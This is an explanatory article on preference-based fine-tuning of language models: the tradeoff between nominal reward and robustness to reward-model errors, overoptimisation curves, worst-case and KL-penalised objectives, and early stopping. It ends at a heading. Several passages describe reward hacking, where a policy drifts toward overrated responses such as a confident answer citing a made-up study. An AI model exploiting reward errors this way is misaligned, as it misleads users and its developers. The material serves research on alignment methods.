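# Balancing nominal reward against robustness to reward errors in preference-based fine-tuning of language models

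## What do nominal reward and robustness mean in preference-based fine-tuning?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It usually comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the language model is then trained to produce high-scoring responses. Some developers replace the people with an AI judge but keep the rest of the procedure.

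The score is only an estimate of what people want. Training that relies fully on it tends to produce responses that score well without being good, while training that guards against every possible error also gives up real improvements. This is the tradeoff between nominal reward and robustness, terms that are older than language models. Xu and Mannor (2006) studied the same tradeoff for automatic controllers with uncertain reward parameters, because planning only for the worst case can make a controller overly conservative.

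### From comparisons to a reward model

Most later work follows the pipeline that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an instruction-following model. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model usually serves as the starting point for further training. A frozen copy, called the reference policy, lets developers measure how far the model in training, called the policy, has drifted. Both can be treated here as probability distributions over responses to a prompt.

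Writing an ideal response is slow, and comparing two responses is much easier, so the contractors next ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. Pairs from all the rankings form the training data for the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

The usual bridge from pairs to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality r(x, y), and that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

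P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 judgements in 100 will favour A. Training lowers the loss −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the rejected one). If the contractor chose A, the loss is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the contractor chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the update narrows the gap by nearly three times as much. Over many labels, these updates cancel out when 73% of the labels favour A.

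The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0. The zero point matters for robust methods that take the lowest score from several reward models. Two models can make the same prediction for every comparison and still score responses at different levels, so these methods need the scores on a common scale first.

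### Raising the reward without drifting too far

In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. The standard objective is:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy π's responses. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

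This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 0.25. Reward errors enter the same exponent, so overrating a response by one point raises its odds by the same factor as a real one-point improvement.

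Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible response. Developers instead approximate the solution by sampling, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) first tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. In fine-tuning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts the score. The update makes the response more likely if its score is above the prediction and less likely if it is below. PPO also removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set ratio in one round, 20% in the best of the settings that Schulman and colleagues tried. They call this clipped objective a pessimistic bound, but the pessimism concerns the size of the update, and clipping does not distinguish wrong scores from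 correct ones. The protection against reward errors in PPO-based RLHF comes from the KL penalty, which developers subtract from the reward token by token.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, replaces the value function's prediction with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. The policy generates 64 responses per prompt in that work. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and the KL penalty is added directly to the loss. Because of the division, scores of 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01 produce the same advantages as scores of 1, 2 and 3, so when responses are nearly equal, small scoring errors can affect the advantages as much as large differences in quality. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that existing algorithms fully "TRUST" the reward signal, even though about 20% of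 the annotations are wrong in PRM800K, a carefully labelled dataset of mathematical reasoning.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the exact solution to express the reward in terms of its best policy, as β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The policy's probabilities still contain an implicit reward estimate that bad comparisons can corrupt, and researchers have since developed robust versions of the DPO loss.

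### Nominal, true, gold and worst-case reward

An example with invented numbers shows how the kinds of reward differ. Someone asks why bread goes stale. Response A is short and correct, response B is correct but rambling, and response C is long and confident but cites a study that does not exist. The reference policy writes C only 2% of the time, so C rarely appears in the comparisons, and the reward model scores it too highly because it sounds confident.

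| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Nominal reward | Gold reward | Alternative 1 | Alternative 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.48 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.02 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

The true reward is the quality that researchers want to improve but cannot observe directly. The nominal reward, also called the proxy reward, is the score from the single estimate they would use for training if they ignored its possible errors. In experiments, researchers use a gold reward as a stand-in for the true reward. It comes from a separate and usually stronger reward model that they do not use to update the policy. Usage varies a little, and Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) use "golden" for the true reward itself in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*.

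Worst-case reward is defined over an uncertainty set, which is the collection of reward functions that a developer treats as possible. Here the set contains the nominal reward and the two alternatives in the table. (Some methods use a set of data distributions instead.) A policy's worst-case reward is the lowest expected reward it receives under any reward function in the set. To calculate it, we average the policy's scores under each reward function, then take the lowest average. Taking the lowest score for each response before averaging can give a lower figure, because those scores may come from different reward functions. Enlarging the set can lower the worst-case reward but never raise it.

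The next table gives the expected rewards of four policies. Two are exact solutions of the KL objective for the nominal reward. The last has the highest worst-case reward possible with this set, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Policy | Probability of A, B, C | Nominal | True | Gold | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 1.54 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| Nominal reward, β = 1 | 0.68, 0.24, 0.07 | 1.83 | 1.61 | 1.53 | 1.12 |
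| Nominal reward, β = 0.25 | 0.31, 0.01, 0.68 | 2.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Best worst case | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.25 |

With β at 1, training on a badly flawed reward still improves the policy, because the penalty keeps C rare. With β at 0.25, the nominal reward rises to 2.68 while the true reward falls to 0.63. Training past the point where the true reward starts to fall while the nominal reward keeps rising is called overoptimisation, and experiments on real models produce curves of the same shape. The gold reward also falls, but by less than the true reward, because the gold model too scores C too high.

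The policy with the best worst case correctly never writes C. It also does not favour A over B, because B has the higher reward under one alternative in the set. Its true reward is therefore 1.50, compared with 1.61 for plain training at β = 1. Some of the nominal reward it gives up was never real quality and some was, but the nominal column alone does not show how much of each.

### Where reward errors come from

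Even a perfectly specified reward model has to learn from noisy labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that is better by one point loses 27% of its comparisons. In the experiments in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of the 300,000 labels drawn from this model differed from their noiseless counterparts. The scaling trend studied in the paper still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper's hypothesis is that extra samples are needed before the noise averages out. Reward gaps estimated from few labels are imprecise. For a true gap of 1, ten labels on the same pair give an estimate between 0.4 and 1.9, within one standard error, and a thousand labels narrow that to between 0.9 and 1.1. A pair with a single label has no finite best-fitting gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the limits of the network and the training run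 keep the gap from growing further.

Annotators also make mistakes, which *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats as flipped labels. If 10% of labels flip at random, a true reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.78, but the responses stay in the same order. Mistakes that lean in one direction are worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and annotator drift, where labels change over time. More labels from the same people would only reinforce the bias in the reward model.

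Annotators also genuinely disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the preferences of contractors in their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. Yan and colleagues found that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time and AI annotators about 64%. Pooling such labels can give a score that represents nobody. If half the annotators see a gap of 3 in favour of A and the other half a gap of 1 in favour of B, the pooled labels fit a gap of about 0.45 for A, whereas the average of the two gaps is 1 for A. Collecting more pairs doesn't solve this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the mixture of annotators behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026),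 in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raise the prior question of whether to estimate an average over everyone, a subgroup's preferences or an individual's, and "true reward" has no single meaning until that is decided.

The instructions to annotators can also shift the target. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, because the team really cared about those two. A reward model that fitted the training labels perfectly would still have estimated a different quantity from the one the evaluation measured.

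The Bradley-Terry model can also be wrong. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example when a different attribute decides each comparison. No three reward values can reproduce such a cycle, so collecting more data does not fix the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss.

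Training itself creates the remaining source of error. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons covered responses from supervised models, and optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that those models rarely produced. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee a good policy. The error that matters is the error on the responses that optimisation favours, and selecting for high scores also selects for overrated responses, as happened with response C.

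Yan and colleagues built a toy version with 8 prompts, 8 possible responses and an ideal annotator. For each prompt, the dataset compared the best response with two others chosen at random, which left five responses without any comparison. Both the reward model and the policy that PPO trained on it ended far from optimal, which Yan and colleagues attribute to thin coverage and disturbances in training. The setting is much simpler than natural language, but annotator error can't explain the result because the annotator was ideal. One remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh data. In its iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* does this with the current policy's responses, mixed with 10% of older data.

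### Robust to what?

A policy is robust to reward errors if its true reward stays high when the nominal reward is wrong. Machine learning researchers also use "robustness" to mean robustness to new prompts, which Ouyang and colleagues tested on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. It can also mean resistance to hostile prompts, which users word to draw out behaviour that the developer tried to train away.

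A policy can easily have one of these properties without the other. A reward model that overrates length produces a policy that gives long-winded answers to every new prompt, so the policy generalises well but has learned the reward model's mistake. A policy trained on a perfectly accurate reward may still fail on a hostile prompt of a kind that was absent from training. The two properties overlap somewhat on unfamiliar prompts because poor prompt coverage also harms the reward model, as Yan and colleagues point out. But a test on unseen prompts detects reward errors only if something other than the nominal reward scores the answers, because a reward model that overrates length will also give long-winded answers high scores in the test.

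## Must robustness cost reward?

A robust policy cannot beat the nominal optimum on nominal reward. It can lose or gain true reward, depending on how wrong the reward estimate is. Changes in nominal and true reward are easy to confuse because developers can measure only nominal reward during training.

The nominal optimum is defined as the policy with the highest expected nominal reward, so no robust policy can score higher. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) gives this inequality for decisions about moving patients into intensive care, and it also holds for language models. The inequality doesn't depend on what people want. As in the bread example, some of the nominal reward a robust policy gives up may never have reflected real quality, so a fall in nominal reward is poor evidence that a robust method did harm.

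### Shifting weight from worst-case to nominal reward

Developers do not have to choose between full trust and full caution. They can maximise a weighted sum:

λ · N(π) + (1 − λ) · W(π)

N(π) is the policy's expected nominal reward, W(π) is its worst-case reward over the uncertainty set, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary training on the nominal reward, and 0 gives pure worst-case training. As λ rises, the best policy's nominal reward cannot fall and its worst-case reward cannot rise.

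To see why, suppose λ rises from a to b and the best policy changes. Write ΔN for the change in nominal reward (new policy minus old) and ΔW for the change in worst-case reward. The old policy was best at a and the new one is best at b, so:

a · ΔN + (1 − a) · ΔW ≤ 0

b · ΔN + (1 − b) · ΔW ≥ 0

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives (b − a)(ΔN − ΔW) ≥ 0, so ΔN is at least as large as ΔW. Each line is a weighted average of the two changes. The upper average is at most zero, so the smaller change must be too, which gives ΔW ≤ 0. The lower average is at least zero, so the larger change must be too, which gives ΔN ≥ 0.

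This argument does not depend on the quality of the uncertainty set. A set chosen at random would produce the same orderly tradeoff, so the tradeoff alone is not evidence that a method protects against real errors. The tradeoff may also be less orderly in experiments, partly because training only approximates the best policy. In addition, when the objective includes a KL penalty, the result applies to nominal and worst-case reward after subtracting the penalty, and the raw nominal reward can dip as λ rises.

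### What caution costs in true reward

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Response A has a nominal reward of 10, but its true reward could be from 0 to 10. Response B has a nominal reward of 8, and its true reward could be from 6 to 8. Response C has a reward of exactly 5. The ranges are independent, so in the worst case every response has its lowest reward at once.

| Response | Nominal reward | Worst case | Weighted score at λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.75 | At λ = 0.9 |
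|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A scores 10λ and B scores 6 + 2λ, so A wins only when λ exceeds 0.75. C never wins, even though it is the only response with no uncertainty, because B has higher nominal and worst-case rewards.

Below 0.75, the policy writes B and gives up 2 points of nominal reward. If the estimate is right, this choice also loses 2 points of true reward. If the true rewards are instead 3 for A and 7 for B, it gains 4 points. The expected loss and gain are equal when the estimate is right with probability 2/3, since 2 × 2/3 = 4 × 1/3. Above that probability, A is the better choice on average.

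Setting λ to the probability that the estimate is right can lead to the wrong choice. Someone who is 70% sure of the estimate, and expects true rewards of 3 for A and 7 for B if it is wrong, should choose A, because its expected true reward is 7.9, compared with 7.7 for B. Setting λ to 0.7 selects B, because the weighted sum uses a reward of 0 for A, instead of 3, for the 30% chance that the estimate is wrong.

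### When the worst case is a real floor

B's worst case of 6 is guaranteed to be a lower bound on its true reward only if the uncertainty set contains the true reward function, because the worst case is the minimum over that set. For example, if annotators share a taste for confident prose that the set doesn't account for, B's true reward could be 2 while its calculated worst case is still 6.

In simple settings, statistics can supply a set of reward values that probably contains the true ones. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a choice among k options, given a fixed batch of noisy ratings for each. Under their noise assumptions, there is a 95% chance that every option's true average lies within √(2 log(k / 0.05)) / √n of its observed average, where n is the option's number of ratings. With three options, the margin is 0.09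 for an option with a thousand ratings and 0.29 for one with a hundred. For an option with a single rating it is 2.9, which is useless when the true averages all lie between 0 and 1.

Fine-tuning is in a worse position because almost none of the responses a policy could generate are labelled. The uncertainty set has to be based on how reward models generalise from the labelled responses, and models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake.

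### Xu and Mannor's result

Xu and Mannor introduced the weighted sum in 2006 for Markov decision processes, in which each action yields a reward and moves a system to a new state. Fine-tuning on single prompts is a one-step Markov decision process, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

They call a policy Pareto efficient if it has the highest nominal reward among all policies with the same worst-case reward. They prove that every Pareto efficient policy maximises the weighted sum for some λ from 0 to 1, and that any policy that maximises the sum for a λ strictly between 0 and 1 is Pareto efficient. When only the rewards are uncertain, and the errors in different states are independent, a form of linear programming finds solutions for every λ in one pass. The decision maker can then see the whole trade-off curve instead of guessing a weight. But language model developers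 cannot list every response, so they have to train a separate policy for each λ, as Yan and colleagues later did.

Their numerical example concerns a machine that costs more to run as it wears. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known price or keeps running it at an uncertain cost. With λ at 1, the nominal cost is 16.79 and the worst-case cost is 29.28. With λ at 0, which is full caution, the nominal cost is about 12% higher, at 18.76, and the worst-case cost is about 12% lower, at 25.68.

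Xu and Mannor then drew the running costs 300 times from ranges centred on the nominal values. Policies with λ near 1 did well on average cost, and cautious policies did better only on measures that heavily penalize large deviations. The estimate was right on average in this simulation, so caution reduced true performance and mainly protected against bad draws. The simulation doesn't cover reward models that consistently overrate one kind of response.

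The result is also weaker when the transitions between states are uncertain. Xu and Mannor give an example in which the best action in a state depends on how the process got there, which can make the problem intractable. Fine-tuning on single prompts avoids this difficulty, but fine-tuning on long conversations may not, because the user's next message is uncertain.

### The case against pure worst-case training

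Xu and Mannor object to pure worst-case analysis mainly because it can produce a policy that is mediocre under every plausible reward. They add that it gives the nominal estimate no special status, even though the estimate may be close to the truth. Yan and colleagues raise the same two objections for language models.

When a robust policy performs only moderately well, it is often because it hedges between possible reward functions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with two actions and two possible reward functions, each of which assigns 1 to a different action and 0 to the other. Always choosing the same action has a worst-case expected reward of 0, while choosing at random raises this to 0.5. The random policy is the best robust policy, but it takes the action with zero reward half the time under either reward function.

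A pure worst-case objective can also leave ties. If the earlier example included a response D with a nominal reward of 6 and a worst case of 6, B and D would score equally at λ = 0, although B is nominally 2 points better. Any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of B, which is why Xu and Mannor's guarantee of efficiency excludes λ = 0. Grand-Clément shows that, under mild conditions, at least one worst-case optimum is Pareto optimal, but others may not be. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) therefore also requires a robust policy to perform as well as possible when conditions are not fully adversarial.

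Whether robustness must reduce reward also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, which developers often choose for convenience. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (2018) compares a set in which errors in different states are independent with one in which they share a few underlying factors. At the largest error size in the comparison, the nominal policy has a worst case of 85.46 with independent errors and 90.04 with shared ones. The robust policy raises the first figure to 86.62 and leaves the second unchanged. These results concern uncertain transitions, but the same problem arises when choosing a set of reward functions. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) replaces the single set with nested sets at different confidence levels. This uses more of what the decision maker knows, but the confidence levels must be roughly correct.

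Shared errors can also change the best action in one state when a second state is added to the problem. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, this happens because a risky action in the first state does well exactly when the second state goes badly. In fine-tuning, a policy might similarly give a risky answer to one prompt to offset possible losses on another. This is good for the average over prompts, but not obviously good for the user who gets the risky answer.

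*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against worst-case objectives in language model training. It compares ordinary training, using PPO or GRPO, with standard distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which here maximises the worst-case reward within a stated distance of the learned reward. The highest gold reward was 0.79 for DRO, 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. DRO reduced gold reward as well as nominal reward, so if the gold model is a fair measure of quality, DRO made the outputs worse. The paper promotes a rival method based on regret, so the comparison isn't neutral, but its theory does suggest why DRO might do badly.

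In the version analysed in most detail, the reward errors for a prompt can total at most δ. The worst error function puts all of δ on the policy's most likely response, so the worst-case reward is the nominal reward minus δ times that response's probability. The best policy then spreads its probability evenly over the top few responses. With nominal rewards of 10, 8 and 5 and δ = 4, the worst-case reward is 6 for always choosing the top response, 7 for an even split between the top two, and 6.33 for an even split among all three. The even split between the top two stays optimal if the second reward is 7 or 9.9 instead of 8. The policy therefore makes no use of the estimated ranking of these two responses, even though that ranking may be correct.

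### Why optimisation finds the large errors

One argument for robustness is that nominal training sometimes risks a large loss for a small gain. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the nominally optimal policy can have worst-case performance of the same order as an arbitrary policy's, even with only two possible environments. *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process* (2022) describes two routes that are nearly equally good nominally. The slightly better one does much worse after a small change to the environment, and the other is then the best choice. Both are constructed examples with uncertain transitions, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

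More generally, selecting for high scores also selects for overrated responses, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose that 100 responses are equally good and that their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-scoring response is then overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 responses, the average rises to about 3.9.

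To help, a penalty must be larger for responses whose rewards are less certain, because subtracting the same amount from every response would not change their ranking. Xiao and colleagues study a pessimistic rule that does this by choosing the option with the highest lower confidence limit. Suppose that every option's true average reward lies within the margin of error around its observed average, and let w be the margin for the best option. The chosen option's true average is at least its lower limit, which is at least the best option's lower limit, which is at least the best option's true average minus 2w. The rule therefore loses at most 2w compared with the best option, however wide the other options' margins are.

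A rule that chooses the option with the highest observed average can lose as much reward as the best option's margin of error plus the chosen option's margin of error. The chosen option's margin can be very large, because options with few ratings are the most likely to have the highest average by luck.

But Xiao and colleagues also show that pessimism is not always best. A pessimistic rule tends to find a good option if the data cover one well. If the data cover only bad options, it chooses one of those, while an optimistic rule chooses an unknown option and does better. Any rule that is optimal in one environment does arbitrarily worse than the best rule in some other environment. If the well-covered options are a random subset, the upper bound on the loss is in most cases lower for pessimism than for both alternatives. With ten options, five of them well covered, it is lower for pessimism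 than for optimism with a probability above 99%.

In fine-tuning, the subset of responses covered by the data is not random, since most comparisons are of responses that an earlier model tended to write. Pessimism will probably work well if those responses are already decent, but poorly if the best responses are of a kind the earlier model rarely produced, because the policy will avoid them for lack of data.

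Yan and colleagues offer some evidence that overrating responses does more damage than underrating them when training language models. They trained one policy on the lowest of several reward estimates for each response and another on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks. It improved more slowly at first on some tasks but kept improving, while the other gradually got worse. Their explanation is that a prompt usually has many good answers, so missing one does little harm, while rewarding a bad one can make the whole policy worse.

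This seems plausible, but the comparison is with deliberate overrating, not ordinary training. Part of the benefit may also come from the policy learning less. In a separate test with purely random rewards, performance fell most when the policy trained on random scores, less when it trained on the lowest of several random scores, and least when every reward was zero. Taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, which weakens the training signal whether or not it is accurate.

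Wang and colleagues also show how reward error can grow as the policy drifts from the reference policy. Let h be the absolute error in a response's nominal reward. For any positive number t:

average of h under π ≤ (1 / t) · [KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log(average of e^(t·h) under π_ref)]

In the earlier bread example, the average error is 0.06 under the reference policy and about 2.0 after training with β = 0.25. The formula with t = 1 gives an upper bound of 2.6. When the KL divergence is small, the average error can be large only if the reward model was badly wrong about responses the reference policy produces.

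## How much robustness do a KL penalty and early stopping already give?

Ordinary preference-based fine-tuning already has two defences against reward errors, the KL penalty and early stopping (ending training before the true reward starts to fall). Neither needs extra reward models or an explicit uncertainty set, so a robust method is worth its added complexity only if it reaches a higher true reward than they do.

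### How far training can go before quality falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how gold reward changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work as the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to 0.

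They optimised against each proxy using PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs, and using best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. This selection still changes the distribution of responses. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000.

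Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b have different values in the two formulas. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold reward rises and b measures how strongly it bends down again. Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data well, without deriving them from theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small drift.

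Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the curve peaks at d = a/(2b), with height a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). At that point a − b·log d equals b, so the height is b·e^(a/b − 1).

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats or about 147 responses. It is still 0.95 with 1,000 responses but only 0.66 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, which is a KL of 7.4 nats.

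The formulas also show how much we lose by stopping at the wrong time. The shares in this table are the same for all positive a and b.

| KL when training stops, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Early stopping is a strong baseline, because a developer who stops reinforcement learning at a quarter of the ideal KL still gets 85% of the available improvement. A fair test compares a robust method with the best point of an ordinary run, since almost any method looks good next to a run that went on far too long. Wang and colleagues compared the highest gold reward of each run (see the previous section), and standard DRO lost to plain PPO on this stricter test.

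### What moves the peak

A single value of a fitted every reinforcement learning run, while b was smaller for larger proxy models, so the peak moves further out and becomes higher as the reward model grows. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes over the same data did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of data size.

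A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. A stopping point found with a small policy may therefore work for a larger one, though two sizes are weak evidence. The stopping point does not carry over between optimisation methods, because PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to make it worse.

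Training without a separate reward model follows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO-style methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fit about as well.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If the policy covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of b·d·log k. In the reinforcement learning example above, four stages would raise the gold reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances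 sum to the total.

Simple noise in the proxy would not cause gold reward to fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, however far optimisation goes. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but stopping early would only lower gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model might learn from moderately long answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

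### Is the KL penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had no measurable advantage over early stopping. When they varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. It also made the policy settle at a certain KL, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training there.

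They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each round, which slows its drift from the starting point. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

Stopping at the right time is harder in practice than in these experiments, because developers cannot observe the true reward. Stopping at a fixed proxy reward is unreliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested constrained PPO, which holds the proxy reward near a threshold chosen from earlier runs. The proxy reward stayed near the threshold while the gold reward kept changing. A KL penalty has the practical advantage of slowing changes to the policy without anyone having to identify when the true reward peaks.

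Not all recent research methods include an explicit KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* kept one in GRPO, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of their regret-based method and measure KL only to set the size of the uncertainty set. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the standard objective with a KL coefficient that can be zero. Neither of these last two papers is a training report for a released model, so they provide little evidence of what developers of commercial models do. Clipping and the number of updates still limit drift when there is no penalty.

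### Why a KL penalty is a form of worst-case training

The KL penalty has a direct connection to worst-case reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, imagine an opponent who changes the reward function after seeing the policy. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward of response y. For any policy π:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = lowest possible value of E_π[r − Δ]

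The opponent may choose any Δ for which the average of e^(Δ(y)/β) under the reference policy is at most 1, so lowering some rewards requires raising others. The left side is the standard training objective, so ordinary KL-penalised training already maximises a worst-case reward. The uncertainty set depends only on the reference policy and β, and a larger β allows larger changes.

The opponent's best choice is Δ(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which lowers the reward of every response that the policy has made more likely. The average reduction under the policy equals the KL penalty, β times the KL divergence.

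In the earlier bread example, with β = 1, the opponent lowers the reward of the short, correct response A by 0.31 and that of the made-up response C by 1.31, and raises that of the rambling response B by 0.69. All three then have a reward of 1.69, so the policy cannot gain by changing how often it gives each one. But in reality C is overrated by 3 points and the other two scores are correct. The penalty protects against errors in proportion to how much the policy favours a response, regardless of the evidence for its score.

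The real errors in the example also lie outside the opponent's set, because the average of e^Δ for them is 1.38. The guarantee can still cover them at a price. Take any pattern of errors h, where h(y) is the nominal reward minus the true reward, and subtract the constant β · log(average of e^(h/β) under π_ref). The shifted errors meet the opponent's limit exactly, so their average under π is at most β · KL. Adding the constant back shows that the average error under π is at most β · KL plus the constant. This is the bound from the previous section, known as the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, with t = 1/β. Subtracting both terms from the nominal reward gives a floor for the true reward:

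| β | Nominal reward | β · KL | Constant | Floor for true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| 0.25 | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.02 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The reference policy's true reward is 1.48, so even at β = 1 the floor does not guarantee an improvement, although the true reward does improve. At β = 0.25, most of the possible loss comes from the constant, which developers cannot calculate because it depends on the true reward. The KL term they monitor during training can look harmless while the reward model is badly wrong about a few rare responses.

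### When a small KL hides a large error

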